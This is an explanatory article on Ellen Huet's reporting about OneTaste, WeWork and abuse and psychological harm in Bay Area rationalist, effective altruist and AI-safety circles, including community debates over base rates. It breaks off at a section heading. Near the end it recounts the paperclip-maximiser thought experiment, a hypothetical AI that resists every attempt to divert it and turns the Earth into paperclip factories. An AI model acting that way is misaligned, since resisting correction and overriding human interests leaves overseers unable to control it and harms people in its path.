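# Ellen Huet's reporting on effective altruism, the rationalists and OpenAI

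## Huet's career and the communities she reported on

Ellen Huet is an American journalist who covers Silicon Valley for Bloomberg News and its magazine, Bloomberg Businessweek. In March 2023 Businessweek published her feature on alleged abuse and psychological harm in a Bay Area community where many people work on the dangers of artificial intelligence. In 2024 she hosted a season of the podcast Foundering about OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman.

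Huet started out at the San Francisco Chronicle, where, according to Miami Book Fair's *Ellen Huet*, she reported on crime and breaking news. She was then a staff writer at Forbes before joining Bloomberg in December 2015. As of November 2026, her own page for her 2025 book, *Empire of Orgasm*, listed her as a features writer at Bloomberg News. A short biography at Porchlight Books, *Ellen Huet*, mentions her interest in "strange and complex subcultures".

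### OneTaste, WeWork and a book

In June 2018 Huet published *The Dark Side of the Orgasmic Meditation Company* in Bloomberg Businessweek. The article was about OneTaste, a San Francisco company that Nicole Daedone co-founded in 2004. OneTaste sold classes in "orgasmic meditation", a 15-minute practice in which a partner, usually a man, strokes a woman's clitoris. Prices ranged from $199 for an introductory class to $60,000 for a year's membership.

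Huet's evidence came mainly from interviews with 16 former staff and community members. Most spoke anonymously because they had signed nondisclosure agreements or feared retribution. They described taking on heavy debt to pay for courses and working very long weeks for little money, and many said that managers had told staff to have sex with one another or with customers. In the article, OneTaste called the comparison with a prostitution ring "outrageous" and denied directing anyone to perform sexual acts. The company also put Huet in touch with nine former staff and customers who spoke well of its courses. Her account has some support beyond these interviews. OneTaste had paid a former sales representative a confidential settlement in 2015, which a person familiar with the matter put at $325,000, and the chief executive conceded that "we took money from people that we shouldn't have".

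The FBI opened an inquiry into OneTaste in 2018, and prosecutors indicted Daedone and her former head of sales, Rachel Cherwitz, in 2023. In June 2025, after a five-week trial, a Brooklyn jury convicted both of forced labor conspiracy. The Justice Department described a scheme of economic, sexual and psychological abuse, with surveillance and intimidation. Daedone received a nine-year sentence in March 2026, and Cherwitz received 78 months, according to the Justice Department's *Onetaste Founder Nicole Daedone Sentenced to Nine Years in Prison*. Huet was still covering the case, and shares the reporting credit with Patricia Hurtado in Bloomberg Government's *OneTaste Founder Sentenced to 9 Years in Prison* (2026). The verdict covers one charge and does not confirm every anecdote in the 2018 article, but it bears out the article's central claim that people inside the company coerced others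 into working for it.

WeWork rented out shared offices, but its co-founder Adam Neumann persuaded investors to value it as something much grander, until its plan to sell shares to the public fell apart in 2019. Huet had long reported on WeWork and was first with several major stories about it, according to the Online News Association's *Foundering*. The first season of the podcast Foundering, a seven-part series about WeWork, began in June 2020. Huet reported and hosted it, and wrote the scripts with the executive producer, Shawn Wen. The series included recordings of Neumann speaking at internal staff meetings. SABEW, an association of business journalists, gave it first prize for audio, and the judges' comments in *2020 Best in Business Honorees* singled out those recordings. The judges also praised its reporting on Neumann's childhood on an Israeli kibbutz and its doubts about whether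 the kibbutz had really inspired the company. Huet and Wen were also finalists for a Livingston Award, a prize for journalists under 35. There were 50 finalist selections from more than 500 entries, according to Wallace House's *Announcing the 2021 Livingston Award Finalists* (2021).

Huet returned to OneTaste in her book "Empire of Orgasm", published in November 2025, after serving as the main narrator of a 2022 Netflix documentary on the company. She had gathered much more evidence by then, including more than 125 interviews, thousands of documents and hundreds of hours of footage, according to a review quoted in Briefly's *SF's 'orgasmic meditation' startup had sordid underbelly, new book shows*. The book was shortlisted for a Northern California Book Award. One reviewer, in an extract on Book Marks, credited Huet with "clinical objectivity" but observed that she accepts the testimony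 of her former OneTaste informants, and wanted more analysis of why such groups turn exploitative.

Whether or not she intended it, these projects are similar in ways that matter for her work on AI. Each features a charismatic founder and followers who rearranged their lives around that founder's vision, and each relies on accounts from former members. Former members know things that outsiders cannot and are freer to talk than those who remain. Relying on them also introduces a bias, because people who left hurt have more reason to contact a reporter than people who left content, so even truthful testimony cannot show how common the harm was.

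For *The Chatbot Delusions*, a more recent Businessweek feature, Huet and Rachel Metz spent two months talking to nearly twenty people who had lost touch with reality after using AI chatbots, or whose relatives had, according to the Online News Association. They also reported on the response inside large AI companies. The feature relies less on former members of a group than Huet's earlier reporting does. It was a finalist in the association's awards for AI reporting.

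### Rationalists, effective altruists and AI safety

Huet's 2023 feature covers several overlapping communities. The rationalists formed around the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky and the forum LessWrong. They try to reason without bias, often by putting explicit probabilities on their beliefs, and many think advanced AI could lead to catastrophe. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation in Berkeley. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), also in Berkeley, developed in close contact with the same group and runs workshops on reasoning.

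Effective altruism, or EA, began separately in the mid-2000s, when two Oxford philosophy students, William MacAskill and Toby Ord, started comparing charities by how much good each achieved for its cost. The movement uses evidence and calculation to find the ways of doing the most good, and its members call themselves EAs. 34th Street (2026) reported on a talk by a student organiser at the University of Pennsylvania, who started from the assumptions that one should do the most good for the most people and that people everywhere are equal. Many members pledge a tenth of their income for life. Some practise "earning to give", taking the best-paid work available in order to donate more.

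A calculation connects these two assumptions to AI safety, which is research meant to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm, including human extinction. Suppose that a project lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million. With about eight billion people alive, it would save an expected 8,000 lives, or vastly more if you also count future generations. By this calculation, AI safety can beat most other charities. But nobody can measure the one-in-a-million figure, and a donor who doubts it has no reason to accept the conclusion. Still, the argument persuaded many EAs and gave them a cause in common with the rationalists.

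People in these communities often lived together in the Bay Area, too. TIME described a Victorian house in San Francisco that EAs, AI researchers, rationalists and young company founders shared to escape high rents. About one resident in three was an EA, and the movement's events often took place there, though the house had no formal tie to it. Keerthana Gopalakrishnan, who moved to the city and volunteered at EA conferences, told the magazine that members there seemed to work together, live together and sleep together. A person's landlord, partner and future employer may all be friends with one another. This overlap also makes it hard to say who counts as a member, a question that came up repeatedly in the arguments of 2023.

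A small number of very rich donors paid for much of this activity. According to the encyclopedia article *Effective altruism*, the movement's backers included the foundation Good Ventures, the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, who had made a fortune in cryptocurrency. Money from Good Ventures and Tallinn also went to AI safety groups, including MIRI. In February 2021, Bankman-Fried launched the FTX Foundation, a charity that gave to several EA organisations.

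### The fall of FTX and TIME's article

FTX was Bankman-Fried's exchange, where customers traded cryptocurrencies and left their money on deposit. FTX had let Alameda Research, a trading firm he also owned, use billions of dollars of those deposits. When doubts about Alameda's finances spread in early November 2022, customers rushed to withdraw. FTX could not pay them all, and on 11 November it filed for bankruptcy. Prosecutors charged Bankman-Fried with fraud the following month, and a jury convicted him a year later. The FTX Foundation also closed in November 2022, which left charities without money they had counted on.

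The company's failure led people to examine Bankman-Fried's philosophy because he had presented his fortune as philanthropy in progress. The New Atlantis, in *Shouldn’t charity serve the needs of recipients, not givers?*, uses him as its example of earning to give, and reporters could reasonably ask whether a doctrine of maximising good had made it easier to excuse fraud. After the collapse he described ethics to a Vox reporter as "this dumb game we woke westerners play". The Harvard Crimson, in *What is Going On With Effective Altruism?*, took this as a sign that his commitment had been insincere. If so, the remark is evidence about him and the judgment of those who had celebrated him, but only weak evidence about the thousands of members who gave away part of their salaries. But the movement was now in the news, and journalists began to look at how it treated its own members.

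On 3 February 2023 TIME published an article on sexual harassment and abuse in EA. It drew on interviews with more than 30 current and former EAs and people who lived among them. Seven women connected to the movement alleged misconduct ranging from harassment and coercion to sexual assault. Much of the alleged misconduct took place in the Bay Area, but the women also described incidents in three other states and abroad. Many spoke anonymously because a few people and organisations controlled the jobs and grants they might want. TIME checked their accounts with other parties to the incidents and people the women had told shortly afterwards, and against documents and screenshots from the time.

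Several of the women blamed the movement as well as the men. A 2020 survey found that EA was more than 70% male. The women described powerful older men who used career connections to approach students. Some said that men had pressed them to join polyamorous relationships, in which partners agree to see other people, and had treated monogamy as irrational. TIME acknowledged that many members, including many women, happily consent to such arrangements, and that there were no current data on how common they are. Sonia Joseph, an AI researcher, said that when she was 22, a prominent man in the field, nearly twice her age, argued to her over dinner in favour of "pedophilic relationships". Her roommate at the time confirmed that Joseph had told her about it.

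The longest case in the article took place in the Victorian house. In late 2021 a woman accused the man who jointly ran it of sexual misconduct, and the woman who ran it with him said that he had once climbed into her bed without her consent. The residents opened a shared document to decide what to do. One of them reasoned that between 1% and 10% of people have committed sexual assault, depending on the definition, so the chance of living with at least one of them was between 27% and 96%. These figures fit the formula 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the share of offenders and *n* the number of people in the house, if *n* is about 31. The arithmetic is sound, but it applies to people picked at random and leaves out the specific allegations two women had made against the man the residents had to judge.

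A mediator then recommended that both leaders step down, although the women had accused only the man. Only he resigned. The two women recalled that the mediator had cast doubt on them, and one remembered her advising, "You should never go to the police." The mediator replied that TIME's sources had misrepresented her words and that she often advises against involving the police because it can retraumatise victims. The man denied both women's allegations. San Francisco police confirmed that the women had filed reports but would not disclose the outcome.

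Julia Wise responded for the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the Oxford charity that supports the movement and whose community health team receives reports of misconduct. She agreed that harassment had occurred and said that over seven years she had dealt with roughly 20 complaints a year, ranging from uncomfortable comments to more serious allegations. But she questioned whether EA itself was the cause, because she saw no clear way to separate the movement's own problems from those of the Bay Area or society at large. That would require comparing the rate of harassment in EA with the rate in a similar population. Nobody can calculate EA's rate, because it keeps no roster and anyone can call themselves a member. Attendance at its conferences passed 6,000 in 2022, but many members never go, and some complaints concern people on the fringes. Victims also often stay silent, so the number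 of complaints understates the problem by an unknown amount. Even if the women's accounts are true in every detail, neither they nor Wise's figures can show whether EA is worse than other places where young people work and live together.

TIME's article distressed people inside the movement. Vox's *Why effective altruism struggles on sexual misconduct* (2023), by a self-described member, called the stories "horrifying and infuriating" and turned directly to what needed to change. Huet's feature appeared about a month later, and readers judged it alongside TIME's. The two articles are not fully independent evidence, since two of TIME's named sources, Joseph and Rochelle Shen, also spoke to Huet. Shen had run an event space close to the movement.

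## What the 2023 Businessweek feature reported

Bloomberg published Huet's feature online on 7 March 2023 as *The Real Life Consequences of Silicon Valley's AI Obsession*. Businessweek printed it in its 13 March issue as *Silicon Valley's Obsession with the AI Apocalypse*. The online version's web address has a third wording, to the effect that effective altruism's problems go beyond Sam Bankman-Fried. The article's two most detailed cases concern people around the rationalist organisations CFAR and MIRI, though the web address suggests a piece about EA.

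### Interviews with eight women

Huet interviewed eight women from different levels of the community. She concluded from their accounts that sexual harassment and abuse are "distressingly common" among rationalists, EAs and AI safety researchers. Five of the women said that men in the community had committed sexual assault or misconduct against them, and some spoke anonymously because they feared retribution.

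Many of the women had come for the ideas and then entered a social scene of house parties and group chats with hundreds of members. Their accounts of it included casual misogyny. A prominent rationalist told one writer that she was a "5-year-old in a hot 20-year-old's body". Keerthana Gopalakrishnan, whom TIME had also quoted, wrote on the EA Forum that attractive women who join EA get many requests to join polyamorous groups, sometimes from men with influence over the movement or its money. Other users heavily downvoted her post, and she eventually removed it.

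Huet opens the feature with Sonia Joseph, who at 14 discovered *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's very popular fan fiction in which Harry uses the scientific method to test spells. Joseph read it four times in her teens and later moved to the Bay Area to work in AI. There she heard stories of sexual misconduct by male leaders. When she asked about them, her peers dismissed the behaviour as minor compared with the threat of an AI apocalypse.

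Joseph later dated an AI researcher who she alleges committed sexual misconduct against her. She reported him to the San Francisco police and asked Huet not to name him. According to Joseph, her allegations divided the community, and people questioned her mental health to discredit her. She eventually moved to Canada, where she still works in AI.

Huet also adds details to Joseph's story, which TIME had already reported, of the older man who defended sex between adults and children during a dinner. Joseph had gone to the dinner, with encouragement from others, because the man, a startup founder of about 40, was close to an influential investor. Joseph says he followed her home afterwards and insisted on staying the night. He slept on her living-room floor, and she felt unsafe until he left in the morning.

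Rochelle Shen described a conversation with a woman who was mediating a sexual misconduct allegation. The mediator repeatedly asked Shen to think about what might happen to the man. "You don't want to ruin his career," Shen recalled her saying. The mediator also told Shen to consider the consequences for the community.

Angela Pang, who was 28, had met rationalists through the question-and-answer site Quora and was delighted to find people who thought as she did. She says that someone in the community assaulted her, at first admitted wrongdoing and later denied it. "Everyone believed me, but them believing it wasn't enough," she told Huet. Pang, who grew up in a violent household, compared the reaction to a time in a grocery store when other shoppers stared at the violence in her family and then went on shopping.

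The most serious account of retaliation comes from a woman Huet does not name. She says a prominent AI researcher sexually abused her, and that after she confronted him she lost job offers, speaking engagements and invitations to AI events. Others in the community told her that allegations of misconduct were holding back AI safety. One person suggested that suicide would be an "agentic" option, the community's word for bold and deliberate.

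These accounts differ in how much an outsider could check. Joseph's police report shows that she made the allegation, but not that it is true. There may be emails about the anonymous woman's lost invitations, but readers can't look for them. Still, the women describe different men and different incidents, so one mistaken or dishonest account would not discredit the others. "Distressingly common" is harder to support, because it is a claim about how often abuse happens and Huet had talked to eight people. LessWrong readers soon raised this problem, along with missing context, in the comments on *Abuse in LessWrong and rationalist communities in Bloomberg*.

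### CFAR and Brent Dill

The best-documented case is that of Brent Dill, a rationalist who had volunteered and worked for CFAR. In 2018 two people publicly accused him of abusing them while they were in relationships with him. Both had been 19, and he was about twice their age. Huet reports that both said he used drugs and emotional manipulation to pressure them into extreme BDSM, far beyond what they were comfortable with. Dill did not respond to her requests for comment.

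In 2017, CFAR appointed a committee of three unpaid volunteers, one of them a CFAR employee, to hear disputes among people who had attended its workshops. A former partner of Dill's complained to the committee in January 2018. In April, the committee advised against banning him, and CFAR's leaders followed the advice. That September, three Medium posts made the allegations public, and the committee responded by emailing a summary of its earlier investigation to some people in the community.

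Huet quotes from this summary, which largely cleared Dill. The committee wrote that he "should be seen as an ally" and praised his "rare kind of agency" and "sense of heroic responsibility".

Two days after the email, CFAR disbanded the committee and banned Dill from its events until a better process could review the case. It called the ban a precaution and not a judgment. It also acknowledged three faults in the email:

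- The committee had named the accuser, who had trusted it to be discreet.
- It had been asked only whether CFAR should ban Dill on the information available, but it seemed to be giving a verdict on him and on all the accusations.
- It claimed to have known already about everything in the Medium posts, which was false.

CFAR went much further in a longer apology in 2019, calling the allegations credible and saying it believed that Dill had physically, sexually and emotionally abused at least two partners. Huet's quotation "terribly inadequate" comes from this later apology, where it describes how CFAR's leaders had reacted to the committee's report in April 2018. The committee had left the abuse allegations out of that report to protect privacy, so the leaders did not know what they were. But they conceded that the report read largely "like a pro-Brent press release" and that they should have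 noticed something was wrong. Huet covers the apology, the disbanding and the ban in one sentence, which makes months of events look like a single response.

CFAR's apology also describes an episode from 2017, before the complaint. Dill helped to staff a summer programme for high school students, although many CFAR employees already thought he was manipulative at times. He invited a student, who was a minor, to leave early and join him at the Burning Man festival. Several employees stepped in to prevent it, but the student had already decided not to go. The student does not believe that they were harmed. CFAR kept Dill away from youth programmes after that, but he went to at least two of its workshop afterparties after his former partner had complained.

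Huet's quotations suggest that the committee misjudged Dill because its members weighed his value to the cause instead of asking whether he was dangerous. CFAR said that it had spent little time vetting guests and volunteers, that it had not made sure the committee learned how to investigate abuse, and that Dill had worked hard to manipulate its staff. Both explanations could be true. Three volunteers had to judge a well-connected man without a proper procedure, and it would not be surprising if they fell back on what their community admired. The committee's own summary is strong evidence that its members considered his usefulness, but it concerns only one committee, which CFAR disbanded within days of the public outcry.

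### Jessica Taylor's psychosis

Huet also reports on psychological harm, mainly through Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at MIRI. Taylor had a master's degree in computer science from Stanford and chose MIRI over a job offer from Google. She joined MIRI in August 2015, according to *The Rationality Trap*, Weiss-Blatt's critical essay about the rationalists. Taylor told Huet that she and a small team at MIRI had thought they might create God, or get it wrong and "destroy everything".

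In 2017 Taylor had a psychotic break, which she described four years later on LessWrong in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*. During it she believed that she was "intrinsically evil", that she had destroyed much of the world with demonic powers and that she was in a hell she had created. She was catatonic for several days, afraid that if she moved she would hurt the people around her.

Huet also quotes Taylor's second post, *Occupational Infohazards*, published two months later. (An "infohazard" is information that is dangerous to know or to spread.) In it, Taylor wrote that her job had included thinking about "extreme AI torture scenarios", in which a future AI inflicts suffering on an enormous number of people. Her colleagues considered this unlikely but so terrible that they had to plan for it. She argued that an ordinary patient's fantasy of being the devil has no connection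 with reality, whereas hers "naturally followed" from what people around her talked about every day.

Taylor gave even more weight to secrecy. MIRI told its researchers not to ask one another what they were working on, in case someone's project was secret. People discouraged her from publishing an estimate of when advanced AI would arrive, because open discussion might bring it sooner and endanger everyone. She had been told for more than a year that a blog post could help destroy the world, and she suggested it was no surprise that she came to think she could destroy it with her mind.

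According to Huet, Taylor acknowledged that she had taken psychedelics for therapeutic reasons. Taylor's posts add that she had left MIRI in June 2017 and that the break came three to four months later, after a psychedelic trip and three nights without sleep. Friends tried to care for her at home for about a week. She then spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital and two weeks in a halfway house. Huet reports this as three weeks in hospital.

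Other people disagreed about the cause at the time. A psychiatrist who writes for a rationalist readership blamed a circle of friends that Taylor belonged to. He said its members encouraged drug use and made people paranoid about MIRI and CFAR. Taylor replied that she had tried psychedelics before she knew the group's central figure well, and she listed dozens of other influences, including her managers and the books she was reading. A leader at MIRI corrected her on several points but wrote that he thought she was truthfully reporting her experiences as she remembered them.

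The content of Taylor's delusions plainly came from her work and her friends, since few people outside that world would have imagined hell in those terms. But that doesn't show they made her ill, because drugs and lack of sleep can bring on psychosis in people who have never thought about AI. Stress at work may well have contributed, but nobody can tell how much from one case.

Huet writes that several people in Taylor's circle had episodes similar to hers, and two died by suicide, in 2018 and 2021. Huet connects these events with the habits of a group that gathered around employees of MIRI and CFAR. Its members called outsiders "NPCs", after the background characters in video games. At parties they "debugged" each other, which meant interrogating someone aggressively to make their thinking more rational, and some used psychedelics to "jailbreak" their minds.

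Taylor's first post partly supports this. She knew of at least three other people close to MIRI and CFAR who had spent time in psychiatric institutions, and at least one of them had worked at MIRI for a significant period. But she also qualified her account in ways that readers of the feature alone would probably not guess. She noted that most people there had no such break, and that it was hard to hold the organisations responsible for people they did not employ. She did not regret choosing MIRI over Google, and she thought ordinary companies often harmed their employees' mental health too.

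### The money behind AI safety

Huet uses funding figures to show how a worry about AI that began on internet forums gained money and status. Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, gave $2 million in 2015 to longtermist causes, which aim to benefit people in the far future. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, one of its chief executives, explained in a blog post why he now wanted to prevent an AI catastrophe. By 2021 the foundation's longtermist grants had passed $100 million a year. Not all of that went to AI, because longtermists also fund work on other dangers, such as pandemics.

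MIRI received $7.7 million from Open Philanthropy in 2019, and Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave it $5 million in cash and cryptocurrency. Bankman-Fried then promised far more and gathered leading EAs to run his Future Fund, which was meant to give away $100 million a year.

Outside his philanthropy, Bankman-Fried invested in Anthropic, an AI company focused on safety. Anthropic announced that the funding round he led raised $580 million. The other investors included Jaan Tallinn. Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site, reported that FTX paid $500 million for its 8% stake. FTX's bankruptcy estate later agreed to sell two-thirds of the stake for $884 million.

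These figures relate to sexual misconduct only indirectly. A few donors were paying for much of the field, so a young researcher who offended the wrong person might lose access to several employers at once.

### Huet's argument

Huet begins her explanation of the abuse with the belief that a catastrophe was imminent. Qiaochu Yuan, a former rationalist, was studying for a doctorate in mathematics at Berkeley when he began to take seriously the idea that AI could wipe out humanity within 20 years. He left his course, stopped planning for retirement and drifted away from friends who were not working to prevent the disaster. He told Huet that people will do "all sorts of crazy stuff" if you convince them it will help to save the world. Yuan and Taylor can credibly describe how the belief affected them, but others may have held it less strongly.

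Huet argues that harm to one person starts to look minor if the whole world is at stake. Someone who accepts the one-in-a-million calculation behind AI safety might credit a researcher with saving an expected 8,000 lives, and so decide to protect him whatever he has done to a colleague. This reasoning is wrong even on its own terms. It leaves out the work his victims would have done, and several of the women Huet interviewed were AI researchers themselves. It also leaves out the people who leave or never join because of him, and the chance that somebody else could do his job.

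Joseph and the anonymous woman both say that members of the community told them, more or less, that AI safety mattered more than misconduct. Their accounts are the feature's most direct evidence that people reasoned this way, although each is one person's recollection of what others said. The committee's praise for Dill also supports this. Huet overstates the case when she says that Shen heard "the same justification" from the mediator. The words Shen recalls do not mention AI, and people in churches, universities and companies also worry about a man's career and a community's reputation. Pang's story fits even less well, since people believed her but did too little.

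Huet then argues that a closed social and professional circle makes it risky to complain. The women who described reporting abuse to the police or to community mediators said that others branded them as trouble and ostracised them, while the men remained protected. The anonymous woman's lost work is the clearest example. Larissa Hesketh-Rowe, a former chief executive of CEA, described a milder form of pressure. She said she had never understood how anyone could tell whether their work was making AI safer, but when high-status people called it vital, others deferred to them. "If you didn't get it, you weren't smart enough," she said. She was talking about opinions on AI, not abuse, but people who are afraid to look stupid over a research question are unlikely to find it easier to accuse a respected colleague.

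There is evidence for each of these steps, but the connection between them is Huet's inference. She writes that "opportunists used the prospect of impending doom" to excuse abuse. Her interviews support a narrower claim, that some people around the accused men talked this way. A tight circle of friends, employers and landlords could discourage complaints even if nobody in it feared AI. Huet's reporting on OneTaste, a group with no interest in AI, described former members who were afraid to speak. To find out how much the belief in impending doom adds, someone would have to compare AI safety with an equally close-knit field with less at stake.

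Huet ends with the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment that Bostrom introduced in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. In it, an AI's only aim is to make as many paperclips as it can. Innovation Toronto's *Frankenstein's paperclips* describes how the AI keeps improving itself, resists every attempt to divert it and turns first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. The AI harms people because they are in its way, and the scenario is meant to show that an AI can be dangerous without human motives such as hatred.

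According to Huet, AI safety researchers all know the story of the paperclip maximiser, but few seem to see the same tunnel vision in their own subculture. Saving the world is "their own kind of paper clip", and she predicts that they will ignore the damage they do on the way. The comparison works fairly well for someone who tells a woman to keep quiet for the sake of AI safety, but badly for the men accused of abuse. A paperclip maximiser has only one goal, whereas a man who uses his position to get sex is pursuing something else, and if he talks about saving the world, he is using it as an excuse. The comparison also leaves out the people in the community who protested about Dill until CFAR acted.

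AI safety is no less important even if every allegation is true. Whether an advanced AI would be dangerous depends on how it works and what people do with it, and bad behaviour in a Berkeley group house isn't evidence for or against the danger. But such behaviour could affect who stays in the field. Joseph still works on AI safety, though she left the Bay Area to do it.

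## How the communities answered the feature

EAs and rationalists were arguing online about Huet's feature by 8 March 2023, the day after it appeared. The user who posted long extracts on LessWrong predicted that readers would respond with "minimization and denial". A moderator disagreed, and mentioned having banned Brent Dill from the site and encouraged Jessica Taylor to publish one of her posts there. Few commenters accused the women of lying. Most of the argument was about what Huet had left out and whether abuse was more common in these communities than elsewhere.

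### Missing context

On LessWrong, the user ChristianKl criticised Huet for not mentioning that several rationalist groups had already banned one of the accused men. fenneko, who read the EA Forum a lot but took little part in the in-person scene, went through the feature passage by passage and made the same complaint. By fenneko's count, organisers had banned at least two of the men. One was Dill, whose ban Huet does report. She does not name the other, so the objection depends on commenters having recognised him correctly, which an outsider can't check.

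If they were right, the omission matters, because Huet writes that women who reported abuse were ostracised "while the men were protected", and a ban is evidence against that. But titotal, another user, replied that the ban was less complete than it sounded. In 2020 an unofficial online meetup for readers of a rationalist blog invited the man to give a talk. Somebody announced the talk on LessWrong, and nobody there objected. A prominent member had also argued that meetups should lift their ban on him. Another commenter thought the community now kept him at about the right distance, but admitted they hadn't investigated the accusations. Huet should have mentioned the ban, though a full account would also have included the invitation.

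fenneko also wanted to know what anyone could have done about the other cases. The feature does not say whether Sonia Joseph told people in the community the man's name, or whether an employer or funder kept supporting him after hearing of her allegation. Without those details, readers can't tell whether an organisation failed her or never knew. On Dill, fenneko was harsh about CFAR, which had "stood by him until there was public outcry". But the outcry had come from the community, and fenneko asked whether that should make people think worse of it or better.

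Angela Pang, one of the eight women Huet interviewed, wrote in the EA Forum discussion that Julia Wise of CEA had handled her case "extremely respectfully". Wise had wanted to ban the man, but Pang had hoped for more options. CEA had since received other reports, and he was now banned. Pang blamed rationalist culture much more than CEA, and said she would have reported everything far sooner if she had known where EA ended and the rationalist community began. The feature reported only that people had believed her and done too little. Her comment reflects better on CEA than that, but it supports Huet's criticism of the rationalists.

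### Base rates

The most common objection was that Huet had not compared these communities with any others. They had thousands of members and had existed for more than a decade, and a reporter could find several terrible stories in almost any group that size. The user fenneko argued by analogy that someone who points out that New York's murder rate is ordinary by American standards isn't saying that murder is acceptable. Another user answered that a victim of assault would still find the comparison dismissive, and that a community should take people's concerns seriously whether or not its problems are more common than elsewhere.

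A LessWrong user called pmk argued that the base rate itself gave reason to worry. If 1% of men harass women, a group of 900 men and 100 women has nine harassers, while a group of 500 men and 500 women has five. The first group has nine times as many harassers per woman, even though men in both groups harass at the same rate. If a share *p* of men harass and a share *w* of the group are women, the number of harassers per woman is *p*(1 − *w*)/*w*.

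Ten per cent is probably too low for EA as a whole. A commenter in a later discussion put the share of women at 26%, based on survey data, which makes the effect much smaller:

| Women in a group of 1,000 | Harassers | Harassers per 100 women |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | 9 |
| 260 | 7.4 | 2.8 |
| 500 | 5 | 1 |

The example also assumes that each harasser bothers the same number of women in both groups. If he instead approaches one in ten of the women he meets, he has fewer targets in a mostly male group. The average woman then faces 0.9 incidents in the first group and 0.5 in the balanced group, so the gap shrinks from nine times to 1.8. The 1% figure is also invented, and men in these communities might be better or worse than other men. Still, women in a mostly male community may well face more harassment even if its men behave no worse than others. That would support Huet's claim that abuse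 is "distressingly common" but weaken her explanation for it, because the example doesn't depend on anyone believing that the world is about to end.

Jason, an EA Forum user, argued that TIME and Bloomberg had probably found only a small part of the problem, because many survivors tell nobody, or only a therapist, and others would not want strangers on a forum to dissect their story. He compared this to drunk driving. The police rarely catch it, so a driver arrested for the third time almost certainly does it often, though a first arrest may follow a single lapse. Another user, Ivy, replied that this was conjecture, and that people were giving old and shocking reports more weight than the good experiences of women like her. Jason is right that there must be more cases than reporters found. But victims stay silent everywhere, so their silence makes EA look worse than other places only if its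 members are especially reluctant to speak. They might be, since a few people control so many of the jobs and grants.

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, wrote on LessWrong that she had never experienced "anything even remotely adjacent to sexual misconduct" in the community, and thought the article was probably very biased. Someone replied that abusers choose isolated and vulnerable people and can be charming to everyone else. Another woman, who posted as whistleblower67 and also worked in AI, said she had experienced abuse in these communities and found the comments horrifying. She no longer wanted to visit the forum. "This is how women get driven out of AI," she wrote. Neither woman's experience shows how common abuse is, but whistleblower67's decision to leave suggests that a survey of current members will miss many of the women who left because of abuse.

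A 2018 survey of readers of the rationalist blog Slate Star Codex had already compared harassment of EA women with that of other women. Of the women who identified as EAs, 18% said someone had sexually harassed them at work, against 20% of other women. Outside work, the figures were 57% and 61%. Only 99 EA women and 270 others answered, so the margin of error on the two-point difference at work is about nine points either way. Among women in California, the EAs reported more harassment than the others, but they were also younger, and the samples were smaller still. The blog's author doubted that the results supported any conclusion. The answers also cover harassment over a whole lifetime, and most of it probably happened outside EA.

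The argument started again in May 2026, when a member named Nathan published *EA sexual harassment* on the EA Forum. He judged that three to six of the 19 cases of interpersonal harm that CEA's community health team had reported for 2021 clearly involved sexual misconduct. Dividing by estimates of the community's size, from 4,700 to 10,000, he calculated a rate of 0.03% to 0.13% a year. Harvard, Stanford and MIT receive disclosures from roughly 0.6% to 2% of their people each year and formally investigate 0.09% to 0.17%. Nathan concluded that EA was not unusually bad and was perhaps better than most places. He mentioned the seven women in TIME's article but did not use Huet's interviews.

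Several commenters said the figures measured different things. Many university employees have to pass on any complaint they hear, but nobody in EA has to tell CEA, and complaints about colleagues may go to an employer instead. Many EAs only read the forum and donate, so they have little chance of harassing anyone or being harassed. One critic first suggested the EA figure might be about 300 times too low. Someone pointed out that this would require thousands of incidents among a few thousand people, and by Nathan's account the critic then lowered the estimate to between two and 20 times. If the figure were 20 times too low, EA's rate would be 0.6% to 2.6%, about the same as the universities' disclosure rates. So the result depends almost entirely on how many cases never reach CEA, which nobody has measured.

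One woman's comment showed how large that number could be. She had attended about ten EA conferences, and at more than half of them men had flirted with her in ways she thought inappropriate for a professional event. This had never happened at the 20 or so other professional conferences she had attended. She had reported none of it, partly because EA is both a social scene and a profession and she was not sure what the rules were. Another woman, who worked in Washington, DC, said groping by drunk older men was normal at work events there. A sober man had done something similar at an EA-adjacent AI policy event, and the organisers had responded far better than she would have expected in industry. Women could therefore judge EA very differently depending on what they compared it with.

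### Whether the comparison matters

Some of Nathan's critics thought he was asking the wrong question. A woman who had organised EA events for more than three years said she would rather make them safer than find out whether harassment there was average. She found it strange that people who wanted to reduce suffering, and gave far more to charity than most, would ask "what's the baseline?" about sexual harassment.

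An anonymous woman who had been in EA for years gave the best answer to this. Women have good reason to be wary of EA if it is more dangerous than other places, but if it is safer, warnings will frighten them away to places where they are more likely to be harassed. Someone deciding whether to join therefore needs the comparison, even if it is hard to make, but an organisation doesn't need it to decide what to do about a complaint. Much of Huet's reporting concerns such complaints, and a low rate of abuse would not excuse the way people treated the women who came forward.

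Users of the forum downvoted Keerthana Gopalakrishnan's post complaining about sexual requests. TIME reported that one commenter called it "bigoted" against polyamorous people and another said it would "pollute the epistemic environment".

In 2023 EA Forum users asked CEA whether it would treat an accused person more gently if their work was valuable, a question central to Huet's argument. *Plans for investigating and improving the experience of women, non-binary and trans people* (Low, Oak and Grabowski, 2023) had announced a study of women's experiences, and readers disliked wording on CEA's website that seemed to treat harassment as bad mainly because it made the movement less effective. Catherine Low replied in the comments for the community health team that if it had good reason to think someone had committed a serious offence such as assault, it would not want them at CEA events, however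 valuable their work. She said the team had made about five exceptions in seven years, because the victim did not want action or because the assault was long ago and the person no longer seemed dangerous.

The policy was looser for minor incidents and rumours. If a grantmaker or conference team saw "a lot of value" in the person and wanted to go ahead, the community health team would try to reduce the risk, for example by talking to the person about their behaviour. So for serious offences CEA ruled out the reasoning Huet described, but it allowed some of it when the evidence was thin. That may be sensible for a clumsy remark, but it is riskier for sexual misconduct, where there are often no witnesses and a true allegation may reach CEA only as a rumour. CEA also changed the wording on its website.

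### CEA's project and the surveys

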